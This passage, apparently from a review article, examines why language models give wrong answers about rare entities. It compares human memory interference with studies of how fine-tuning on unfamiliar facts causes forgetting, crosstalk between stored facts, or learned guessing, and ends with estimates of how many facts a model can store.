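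The language models showed weak or no false memory of the missing words. GPT-4.1 studied 120 words from eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists and recognised all of them. It also accepted 11.4% of the missing words, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. The two open models rejected every missing word. Cao and colleagues regard the GPT-4.1 result as highly consistent with human behaviour. The effect is in the same direction, but it is much smaller than in people, who accept the missing words about as often as studied ones.

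In an earlier study, *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) measured models' confidence rather than their errors. They gave six models lists of items from ten categories, such as birds, and asked whether a particular item was present or absent. They expected models to be less sure that a typical bird, such as a robin, was absent than an atypical one, such as a penguin, because typical birds share more features with other birds. Only two models, Mistral and SOLAR, clearly showed this pattern, and only for items that were in fact absent.

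Roberts and colleagues then recreated Anderson's design with 26 facts such as "The nurse is in the studio", using only those two models. When a pair was absent, both models were less confident of its absence if the person had a high fan. The fan of the place had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. When the pair was present, neither model's confidence depended significantly on fan. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can be almost certain of an item it finds in the list, but there is always a chance that it has overlooked an item it doesn't find.

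The greater effect of the person's fan resembles what Radvansky and Zacks found in people. But it doesn't show that the models build scenes, because a difference in attention to the two cues would also produce it. Roberts and colleagues also analyzed only answers above a minimum probability, a threshold they chose after looking at the data. They acknowledge that the effects may be too weak to make models answer wrongly.

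### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

All these tests put the facts in the prompt. A model can use attention to compare a question with the original words of every fact on the list, whereas a person in Anderson's experiment had to rely on memory. This may be why GPT-4.1 recognised almost every studied pair at every fan. A question about a rare entity usually comes without such a list.

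The category experiment of Roberts and colleagues comes a little closer to testing parametric memory, since models learn from training data that robins are typical birds. But the answer still depended on a list in the prompt. The overshadowing experiments described earlier are more relevant because they tested facts stored in the weights. Models often failed to recall the rare facts in those experiments, but they rarely failed to recall studied pairs in the prompt.

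The human results show that interference can cause false memories in a working memory system, and that a better cue can sometimes overcome the interference. They provide little direct evidence about how a language model stores a birthplace or a dissertation title.

### Well-known and little-known subjects

The fan effect also seems to be the opposite of the pattern in language models. It makes facts about much-discussed subjects harder to retrieve, while language models make most of their errors on subjects that texts seldom mention.

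ACT-R can account for both, because a fact's base level rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Suppose someone has met each of 100 facts about a celebrity 1,000 times, and each of two facts about an obscure person three times. The base level of the celebrity facts is higher by ln(1,000/3), or about 5.8, while the higher fan of the celebrity's name lowers their activation by only 0.5 × ln(100/2), or about 2.0. The celebrity facts are therefore still far easier to retrieve, even though 50 times as many facts share the name.

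A question also contains cues other than the name. An obscure researcher's name may be linked to two or three facts, but "doctoral dissertation" is linked to many titles, and a common surname to many people. For a rare entity, most of the competition probably comes through these shared cues. The title *Choke*, for example, is linked to at least two authors.

Both the human experiments and language models' errors about rare entities therefore involve answers competing for the same cue. When an entity is rare, the right answer is only weakly linked to the cue, so a competing answer can more easily displace it. A person may then give up or feel that the name is on the tip of their tongue, whereas a language model often produces the strongest competitor.

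### Confabulation in the clinic

The clinical term "confabulation" only partly fits these errors. Amalgamated answers from language models do resemble patients' false accounts, which often contain real memories in the wrong time or place. For example, a retired patient may describe a morning at the office as if it had happened that day.

Clinical confabulation follows brain damage or disease, often in the frontal regions that help people check what they remember, and it mostly concerns the patient's own life. A language model gives wrong answers about rare entities while working normally. A closer parallel is what the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman (1987) called provoked confabulation, in which someone responds to a question by going beyond what they can remember. He found that healthy people made similar errors when recalling a story after a long delay.

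## What fine-tuning on new facts does to old ones

Language models likely have a counterpart to the retroactive interference that psychologists found in people. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. People or other models write the answers, some of which contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining.

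Leo Gao in 2021, and John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg in 2023, suggested that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know could teach it to invent answers. Suppose a model does not know where Benedict is, and developers train it to answer "Hubbard County". Because nothing in its weights supports that answer, the model may learn to name a plausible place whenever a question asks for one. This would be learned guessing rather than interference between new facts and old ones, but either would make the model fail on questions it previously answered correctly.

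### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions generated from the database Wikidata. They first measured what the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions with answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness. These 170 answers placed each fact in one of four categories:

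- Highly known (24% of facts): the top answer was right with every prompt.
- Maybe known (23%): the top answer was right with some prompts. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan, the capital of the whole country.
- Weakly known (17%): the top answer was never right, but at least one of the random answers was.
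- Unknown (36%): no answer was right.

The facts in the first three categories are encoded, since the model could produce each of them in at least one context. The Belmopan error looks like overshadowing, although nobody traced its cause.

### Accuracy falls as the model learns new facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all. No subject or answer in the test questions appeared in the training questions, so the model had to answer the test from what it had learned in pretraining.

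The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its accuracy had fallen, especially when the share of unknown facts was high. Removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed accuracy at the peak but made it much higher after 50 passes. Unknown facts therefore reduced accuracy mainly after the model had learned them, and stopping training at the peak (early stopping) largely avoided the loss.

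A straight-line formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. The formula explained 86% of the variance. If half of the training facts are unknown, learning all of them should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. The measured accuracy for that training set fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes, which is also 4.2 points. (Accuracy is low throughout because a third of the test questions concerned unknown facts.)

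The harm also extended to seven kinds of question absent from the training set, where the coefficient of U was −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are can thus make a model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns to give answers its knowledge doesn't support.

Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented many errors. At its peak, the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and that accuracy did not fall with longer training. But it answered only about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers, so it also abstained on questions it could have answered.

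Fine-tuning only on partly known ("maybe-known") facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% at the peak, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Nearly all of the gain was on other partly known facts, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. The model can evidently learn to make better use of weak memories, at least when its training includes facts of similar strength.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. They also counted a fact as lost whenever the fine-tuned model answered wrongly, even if the weights still held it.

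### What happens in a model trained on invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so that they could control exactly what the models had seen. The main model had 44 million parameters and learned six facts, such as birthplace and employer, about each of roughly 64,000 people. The researchers tested it on unseen sentences about the same people.

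The model quickly learned how common each answer was. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of a model with no information about any individual. This resembles the stage in Nichani and colleagues' theory when the model answers from the relation alone. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was learning to direct attention from the answer's position to the person's name. When the team gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

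As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also became overconfident about 16,000 people it had never seen. The best prediction for a stranger was to give each birthplace a probability that matched how common it is. Instead the model favoured particular birthplaces, and its predictions became worse than if it had known nothing about anyone. It was still less confident about strangers than about people from its training data. Crosstalk is a natural explanation, because a new name's key overlaps with stored keys and retrieves parts of other people's facts. If so, the model answers wrongly because it lacks the fact, and interference determines which wrong answer it gives.

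Zucchet and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred training steps, its recall of the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing biographies of the original people into the new data, a method called replay, reduced how much the model eventually forgot but did not prevent the initial drop.

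The model's attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, so the team suspected the feed-forward layers. They trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, to store 8,192 random key-value pairs. Training it on more pairs reproduced both the collapse and the partial benefit of replay. This supports interference as the cause, since the network had no language, no question format and no option to abstain that training could discourage. Its keys were random directions in 64 dimensions, which typically overlap by 1/√64, or 0.125, so new facts could disturb old ones even if they weren't especially similar.

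### Less attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that attention did change when fine-tuning also taught a model to answer questions. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major subject, and used further pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them. For fine-tuning, they took known facts from half of these 2,000 people and unknown facts from the 1,000 people left out of pretraining. The other half of the 2,000 appeared only in the tests.

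After fine-tuning on known facts of all four kinds, the model answered 54.9% of the test questions about birth years correctly. When the training questions about birth years were about unknown people instead, accuracy on birth years fell to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other three kinds also fell by more than half when the training facts of that kind were unknown. The kinds that still had known examples in training lost only about 1.5 percentage points on average. Even a small number of unknown facts greatly reduced accuracy if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind.

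Dang and colleagues then measured the model's attention to the person's name as it produced the first token of the answer. As the share of unknown facts rose, this attention fell along with accuracy. A model that uses the name less relies more on the rest of the question, which is the same for every person.

To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, the team added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. The penalty reduced the damage to facts of the same kind as the unknown examples, and to a separate set of real facts from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, so declining attention to names cannot fully explain the errors.

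The order of training also mattered. In a method called KnownPatch, the model trains on unknown facts first and on a smaller number of known ones at the end. This gave better results than the same examples in random order, even when known facts made up only 5% of the data. At 20%, accuracy on the invented people approached that of a model trained only on known facts. The late examples also helped with kinds of fact that they did not include. They contained none of the test facts, so the model could not have relearned those facts from them. Much of the loss from training on unknown facts therefore seems to be a failure of recall.

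Dang and colleagues also studied why the damage spreads from one task to another. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and tested it on reworded versions. Accuracy fell by 17–19% on versions with similar wording, whether or not the meaning had changed, but only by 6–7% on versions with different wording. The damage therefore depended far more on shared words than on shared meaning. Shared words also play a role in overshadowing.

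### New facts that appear in unrelated answers

A model can also take a wrong answer from a newly learned fact. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text was built around one of 12 keywords. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also named vermilion as a colour of sand and human skin.

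The team measured this leakage by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. Leakage was much weaker for prompts on another theme, such as jobs. As in overshadowing, the wrong answer fits the part of the question that both facts share, but its strength comes from recent training rather than frequency.

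The best predictor of leakage was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 leaked into other answers, while more predictable ones hardly did. The pattern held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families and appeared after a model had been trained on a text only three times. It was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

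One possible reason is that a surprising word requires larger changes to the weights. In PaLM 2, leakage and memorisation did increase together during the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama they did not. Sun and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism.

Two methods reduced leakage. The first adds intermediate explanations to the text to make the keyword less surprising, which reduced median leakage by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other models. The second discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights, which reduced median leakage by 96% in PaLM 2 while the model still remembered the text. This second result suggests that real networks can, to some extent, store a fact without creating crosstalk, whereas in the simplest associative memory the same change to the weights does both.

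### Whether weakly held facts suffer more

Most of these experiments measure the loss of facts that a model knew well, whereas facts about rare entities are usually weak or missing. Applying the results to rare entities requires showing that weak facts are easier to disturb. The theory of crosstalk gives a reason to expect this, because when the correct answer scores only slightly higher than a wrong one, a small change in scores can reverse their order.

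*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* provides some evidence that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model less accurate on old ones. It uses the categories of Gekhman and colleagues, which describe how well a model already knows a fact. After a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned on a mixture of highly known and unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 13 points on other highly known facts and by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, on maybe-known facts. Two larger models lost 11–12 points on the highly known facts and 18–19 on the maybe-known ones. The paper also tests overlap against limited capacity and learned guessing as explanations.

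Part of this difference comes from fine-tuning itself. When the smaller model was fine-tuned only on highly known facts, its accuracy ended at about 95% on highly known test facts and 60% on maybe-known ones. Adding unknown facts to the training set lowered those figures by about 15 and 17 points, respectively. The relative drop was still larger for maybe-known facts, at 28% compared with 16% for highly known ones.

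Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between highly known and maybe-known facts depends on the amount of damage. With a natural mixture of facts, continuing training from the peak to 50 passes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on highly known facts and 5.9 on maybe-known ones. Fifty passes on unknown facts alone left accuracies of 55.8% and 36.6%, compared with 97.5% and 68.2% after the same training on maybe-known facts, a loss of a little under half in both groups. A small disturbance may reverse mainly the thin margins, while a large one also reverses many of the wide ones.

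In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, the model recalled about 14% of the weakly known facts after training on the mixture, but only 4–5% after training on highly known facts alone. Fine-tuning on familiar facts can therefore protect strongly known facts while making the weakest ones harder to recall.

### Fine-tuning on little-known facts

These categories describe how reliably a model answers, which only loosely reflects rarity. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied popularity directly in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them into halves by how popular their subjects were. The more popular half included the actor Vanessa Angel, for example, and the other included the much less popular Edwin Wallock. Both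 halves had the same kinds of question and the same answers.

The test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail. Llama-7B scored 44.5% after fine-tuning on the popular half and 37.4% after fine-tuning on the less popular half. The two versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the gap widened as the test included less popular ones, so fine-tuning on obscure people did the most harm to recall of other obscure people. Both versions still did much better than the original model, which scored 20.1%.

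Some of the less popular facts may have been new to Llama. To rule this out, Ghosal and colleagues ran a simulation in which the model could recall every fact before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on popular facts still gave results about ten points better. The advantage shrank with longer pretraining, presumably because the rarer facts were stored more strongly.

Their explanation again involves attention. In a one-layer transformer, the strength of a stored fact is the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer, or uᵀWk in the notation of the simple associative memory. The relation also gives scores to common answers. Suppose the relation gives "actor" a score of 2, and attention weights the subject and relation equally. If the fact has a strength of 4, the right answer scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, which beats the 0.5 × 2 = 1 for "actor". If the fact has a strength of 1, the right answer scores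 only 0.5 and loses to "actor", even though the weights still hold the fact.

Fine-tuning shifts attention toward whichever supports the right answer more, the subject or the relation. This is likely to be the relation when the fact is weak and the answer is common. The increased attention to the relation affects every question that shares it, so many weak training facts can together suppress the recall of others. Consistent with this, Llama-7B attended less to names after training on the less popular half of the facts.

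In this mechanism, one fact affects the recall of another through the attention they share. Their keys do not need to overlap, since the proof gives all tokens perpendicular vectors.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Models make errors about rare entities even without fine-tuning on new facts. These experiments can help explain those errors only if similar damage occurs during pretraining. New names appear throughout pretraining, and each could disturb older facts. Repetition protects frequent facts, as replay does, but not a fact that appears only once.

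Zucchet and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes the effect of fine-tuning on rare people from that of fine-tuning on new ones. They pretrained a model on 128,000 invented people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the others. The model recalled the frequent people well but got only about half of the facts about the others right. Fine-tuning on the less frequent people raised that figure to nearly 70%, without the rapid loss of old facts that fine-tuning on new people had caused. Further training on a rare person may therefore do little harm to other memories, while training on many new people can do a lot.

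## Whether overlap, limited capacity or learned guessing causes the loss after fine-tuning

There are three main explanations for why a model that could place Milan in Italy may get it wrong after fine-tuning on new facts. The new facts may have disturbed the old one because their keys overlap. They may have taken up memory that the old one needed. Or training may have taught the model to guess rather than rely on what it knows. Guy Kaplan, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues test these explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, the source of the earlier accuracy figures for highly known and maybe-known facts.

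Each explanation implies a different pattern of loss. If learned guessing is the cause, the loss should depend on how many unknown facts the training set contains, regardless of their subjects' names. Limited capacity should affect all old facts about equally, while overlap should mainly damage old facts about subjects similar to those in the training set.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues used only questions about what country a place is in. They invented names such as Bergadena by recombining tokens from real names, discarding any that were real places, and compared them with random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They paired each invented place with a random real country, with roughly the same number of places per country. The question wording and training method stayed the same, so the two conditions differed only in the names.

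They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on between 1,000 and a million of these facts, together with real facts it could already recall. They then tested it on other real places that were not in the training set and whose countries it had reliably named before fine-tuning.

The model learned all the invented facts in both conditions and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on the held-out real places fell 39 points below its peak. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. A million new facts still lowered accuracy by 38–41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with identifiers.

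A second experiment varied the resemblance in steps. The team replaced one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. Before training, they measured the average cosine similarity between the invented places and real cities in the model's last layer. (Cosine similarity is the overlap of two vectors after scaling both to length 1.)

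| Kind of name | Overlap with real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rose with the overlap. Since the team measured the overlap before fine-tuning, it cannot be a side effect of the damage.

### Whether the model ran out of memory

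The results for identifiers are strong evidence that limited capacity did not cause this loss, because the model learned a million new facts and forgot very little. The model also still gave correct answers for at least 90% of the known facts in the training set, even though their names presumably resembled the invented ones as much as the held-out names did. Its weights could evidently hold both old and new facts when training kept correcting the old ones.

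The experiment did not come close to filling the model's memory. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so a million such facts contain less than eight million bits of answers, which is very little for a network with 1.5 billion parameters. Capacity could still matter in pretraining, which involves far more facts.

### Whether the model learned to guess

Learned guessing is harder to rule out. Kaplan and colleagues argue that it should have caused similar losses in both conditions, because the model saw equally many unknown facts. However, a habit of guessing may also spread more easily between similar names. Training on Bergadena could teach a model to guess about anything that looks like a town, while training on identifiers could teach it to guess only when a name starts with "Loc_". That prefix also helps the model keep new facts apart from old ones, which real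 names would not do. The experiment with intermediate names doesn't settle the matter, because names with more identifier tokens also look less like towns.

The wrong answers could help distinguish the two explanations. Crosstalk should tend to make the model place Milan in the countries of the invented towns whose keys are most similar to Milan's, whereas guesses should depend little on the name. The paper does not break down the wrong answers this way.

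Changes inside the model give some further support to overlap. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the vectors of the held-out places in a middle layer and measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity to their original values. In the 10,000-fact experiment, drift reached about 5% during the first pass through the data with either kind of name, as the model learned the question format. It then stayed at that level with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. The vectors of the held-out places also shifted relative to one another and became less similar to those of the invented places. The team interprets this as the new places forming their own clusters and displacing the vectors near them.

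A change in answering habits would not obviously move the vectors of place names. The extra drift is therefore evidence for overlap, although the drift could accompany the loss without causing it.

### How one training step disturbs an old fact

The theory in the paper starts from the simple associative memory described earlier, in which the score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀWk_x. Suppose the model is learning that Bergadena is in Greece. It converts the scores into probabilities, and p_y is the probability of answer y. The training loss is −log p_Greece. Its slope with respect to the score of an answer is p_y for every wrong answer and p_Greece − 1 for Greece. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

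ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

Here ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The change is a single outer product (a rank-one update) and has the same form as the terms that stored the original facts.

Multiplying this update by Milan's key shows how it affects questions about Milan. The score of answer y for Milan changes by

η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

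The factor in square brackets depends on the answers, and the last factor is the overlap of the two keys. If the answer vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the bracketed factor for Greece is 1 − p_Greece, which is close to 1 when the fact is new. With a learning rate of 0.1, an early step then adds about 0.07 to Greece's score for Milan if the overlap is 0.71, but only 0.01 if it is 0.1. As the model learns where Bergadena is, p_Greece approaches 1 and each step adds less. This fits the results on real facts, where the loss levelled off once the model had learned the new ones.

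Many new facts push the scores in different directions and partly cancel out. For their combined effect on an old fact, Kaplan and colleagues derive the approximation

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where

- m is the old fact's margin before fine-tuning.
- d is the number of dimensions.
- S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new keys, which equals the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap.
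- g is a decreasing function.

An old fact is more likely to be lost when the learning rate is higher, there are more new facts or the overlap is greater, and less likely when its margin is wide and there are many dimensions. Quadrupling the number of new facts has the same effect as doubling every overlap.

The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but the drift measurements show that they move. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but in the largest experiment each country was the answer for thousands of invented places. The team therefore uses the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

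Even that only partly fits the measured overlaps. For a million identifiers, S is at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, it cannot exceed 10,000, because no cosine similarity is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but the loss was about 4 points for them and 10.3 for the name-like places. This may be because all the vectors share a large common component, which would make even unrelated names fairly similar. When the countries are balanced, this component would raise every country's score by about the same amount, so it would not change which country scores highest. The overlap that matters for identifiers may then be much smaller than 0.45.

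### Whether weakly stored facts go first

If a fact's margin protects it, facts with narrow margins should be forgotten first, and these should include facts about rare entities. If the disturbance is normally distributed, a fact whose margin is three times the typical disturbance has about a 0.1% chance of being forgotten, while one whose margin equals the typical disturbance has about a 16% chance. If the disturbance doubles, these chances rise to about 7% and 31%, so the strong fact is also at risk and the relative gap between the two narrows.

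Kaplan and colleagues did not directly test whether overlap does more damage when the margin is narrow, because they measured neither the margins of individual facts nor how often those facts appeared in the pretraining data. The closest evidence is the larger loss on maybe-known facts described earlier, but weakly known facts did not follow that pattern. The experiments with invented places measured loss only on highly known facts, so they don't show whether it does either.

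A larger loss among weak facts would not rule out learned guessing either, because a model that has learned to guess when unsure would probably guess more often about facts it holds weakly.

### Remedies as evidence about the cause

In self-distillation, a model learns partly from a copy of itself. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as a form of knowledge distillation in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts with a combined loss:

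total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × divergence from the teacher's probabilities

The divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how heavily this counts. The penalty applies to the model's output, so the weights can change freely as long as the output stays similar.

The team tested this on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. With self-distillation, it ended at about 91%, a loss of 2 points. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. This is further evidence against limited capacity as the cause, because the model kept the old facts while learning almost as many new ones.

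Penalising changes to the weights helped much less, with held-out accuracy ending at 81%. No other method that restricts the weights exceeded 83%. A possible explanation, based on the associative-memory theory, is that a weight penalty limits all updates in the same way, regardless of which old facts they affect, while self-distillation directly limits changes in the scores of competing answers.

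Experiments on 10,000 name-like places support this account. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position cut the loss from about 10 points to about 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10. The penalty therefore helps when it covers the plausible answers, as expected if strong competing answers are displacing old facts. Full self-distillation also kept the drift of the held-out places near 5%.

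These results don't show whether overlap or learned guessing causes the loss, because a penalty on changes in output should also prevent a model from learning to guess.

Training only part of the network gives clearer evidence. When only its attention layers were updated, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned just 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on held-out facts was still 93%. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave much the same result as updating everything, with 94% of the new facts learned and held-out accuracy at 78%. The attention-only model had trained on the same questions and answers, so seeing answers it did not know was not enough to cause the loss, which counts against the simplest version of learned guessing.

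In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, however, training all the attention layers did not prevent forgetting. To prevent it, the team had to limit updates to one type of weight matrix within those layers. They conclude that the loss depends on how much new factual content the model learns, whichever part of the network learns it.

The remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that contains facts only incidentally. After training on 15,000 of its examples, accuracy on held-out facts was below the highest value in any run by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. However, the test had only 229 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by just 2.6 points from its starting value.

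### The case for learned guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known case for learned guessing in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts and said that fine-tuning teaches the model how to use the graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on a question about it teaches the model to answer from the graph. But training on the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, *Solo*, teaches the model to guess if that title isn't in the graph. Training a model to withhold an answer that is in the graph would teach it to withhold other answers it could give correctly.

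People who write training answers usually can't tell which of these lessons they are teaching, because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, concludes that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. This penalizes false answers, whereas training on human answers rewards the model for copying facts it doesn't know.

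A reader commenting on Goldberg's post objects that the argument treats the graph as fixed, whereas fine-tuning all the weights also changes the stored facts. Training on the question about *Solo* could then teach the model the title. But changing the stored facts also allows interference, so fine-tuning could still do harm even if the objection is right.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest experimental evidence for learned guessing. Kang and colleagues argue that a model cannot easily connect an unfamiliar question to its answer but can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. In their theory, the model learns the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss across all the unfamiliar training examples. It then gives this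 "blind guess" whenever a question is unfamiliar.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In one training set, the correct letters for both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the correct letter for unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. Both models tended to predict the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

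The same thing happened when models were trained to answer "I don't know". On TriviaQA, a model trained to give this answer to unfamiliar questions gave it more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to random questions, and how often it gave that answer did not depend on familiarity.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Kang and colleagues awarded 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained instead.

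The team also applied the idea to longer answers. A model fine-tuned on ordinary plot summaries described *Sam and Friends*, a series of short puppet films, as being about a small yellow dog. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward model (a second model that scores answers) trained to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. In biographies, the share of true facts was 47% with ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with a standard reward model and 64% with the researchers' reward model.

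These experiments show that fine-tuning strongly affects what a model says when it doesn't know the answer, but not that it makes a model forget facts it knew well, because the models still favoured correct answers to familiar questions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. Kaplan and colleagues mainly measure the loss of highly known facts, so overlap and learned guessing could both operate in the same model. Overlap could weaken a fact until the model treats the question as unfamiliar, and learned guessing could then supply the answer.

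Some of the loss of known facts looks more like learned guessing. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, the loss spread from questions about places to questions about companies, which are quite different subjects. Their "I don't know" answers helped, but this fits both explanations, because those answers remove the examples of unsupported answers and the new facts that could cause interference.

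Dang and colleagues observed a loss of attention to names, which could be one way a model comes to guess, since an answer that ignores the name is close to a blind guess. They confirmed their main findings in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Similar wording spread errors in their experiments, but it cannot explain the difference between Bergadena and the identifiers, because both appeared in the same question.

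### From new facts to rare ones

The experiments with invented places used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one relation. The forgetting of real facts and the benefit of self-distillation also appeared in larger models, but the team reports no test in those models comparing name-like places with identifiers. Overlap may also work differently for people or books, whose names follow different patterns and whose answers are less often shared.

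The result is harder to apply to rare entities. The experiments measured how learning new facts in a separate stage of training affected established ones, whereas pretraining mixes old and new facts together. Like the held-out places, a fact that appears only once is not protected by repetition, but it starts out far weaker than they did. Kaplan and colleagues also distinguish the forgetting they study from errors caused by gaps in what a model learned during pretraining.

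## Errors that follow from storing too many facts in too little memory

Although a million invented places did not fill a model's memory in fine-tuning, the far larger number of facts in pretraining text might. Running out of room is easy to confuse with interference because both can make a model get facts wrong that it has seen. But a memory can be too small without corrupting the facts it stores. If a town's phone book had too few pages, the printer could leave out half the residents and keep every listed number correct, or list everyone and round off the last digits, which would make many numbers wrong. Interference can occur even in a memory with plenty of room.

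### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit in a model of a given size. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A model can't infer random facts, so it must have stored any it reliably gets right. Storing one of 200 birth cities takes at least log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and storing one of 67,200 birth dates takes about 16. A whole biography takes about 47 bits, not counting the name.

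After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold roughly four million of these biographies. With only 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and facts about rare entities usually appear far fewer than 100 times.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained was memorised. The 2026 version, titled *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps this estimate.

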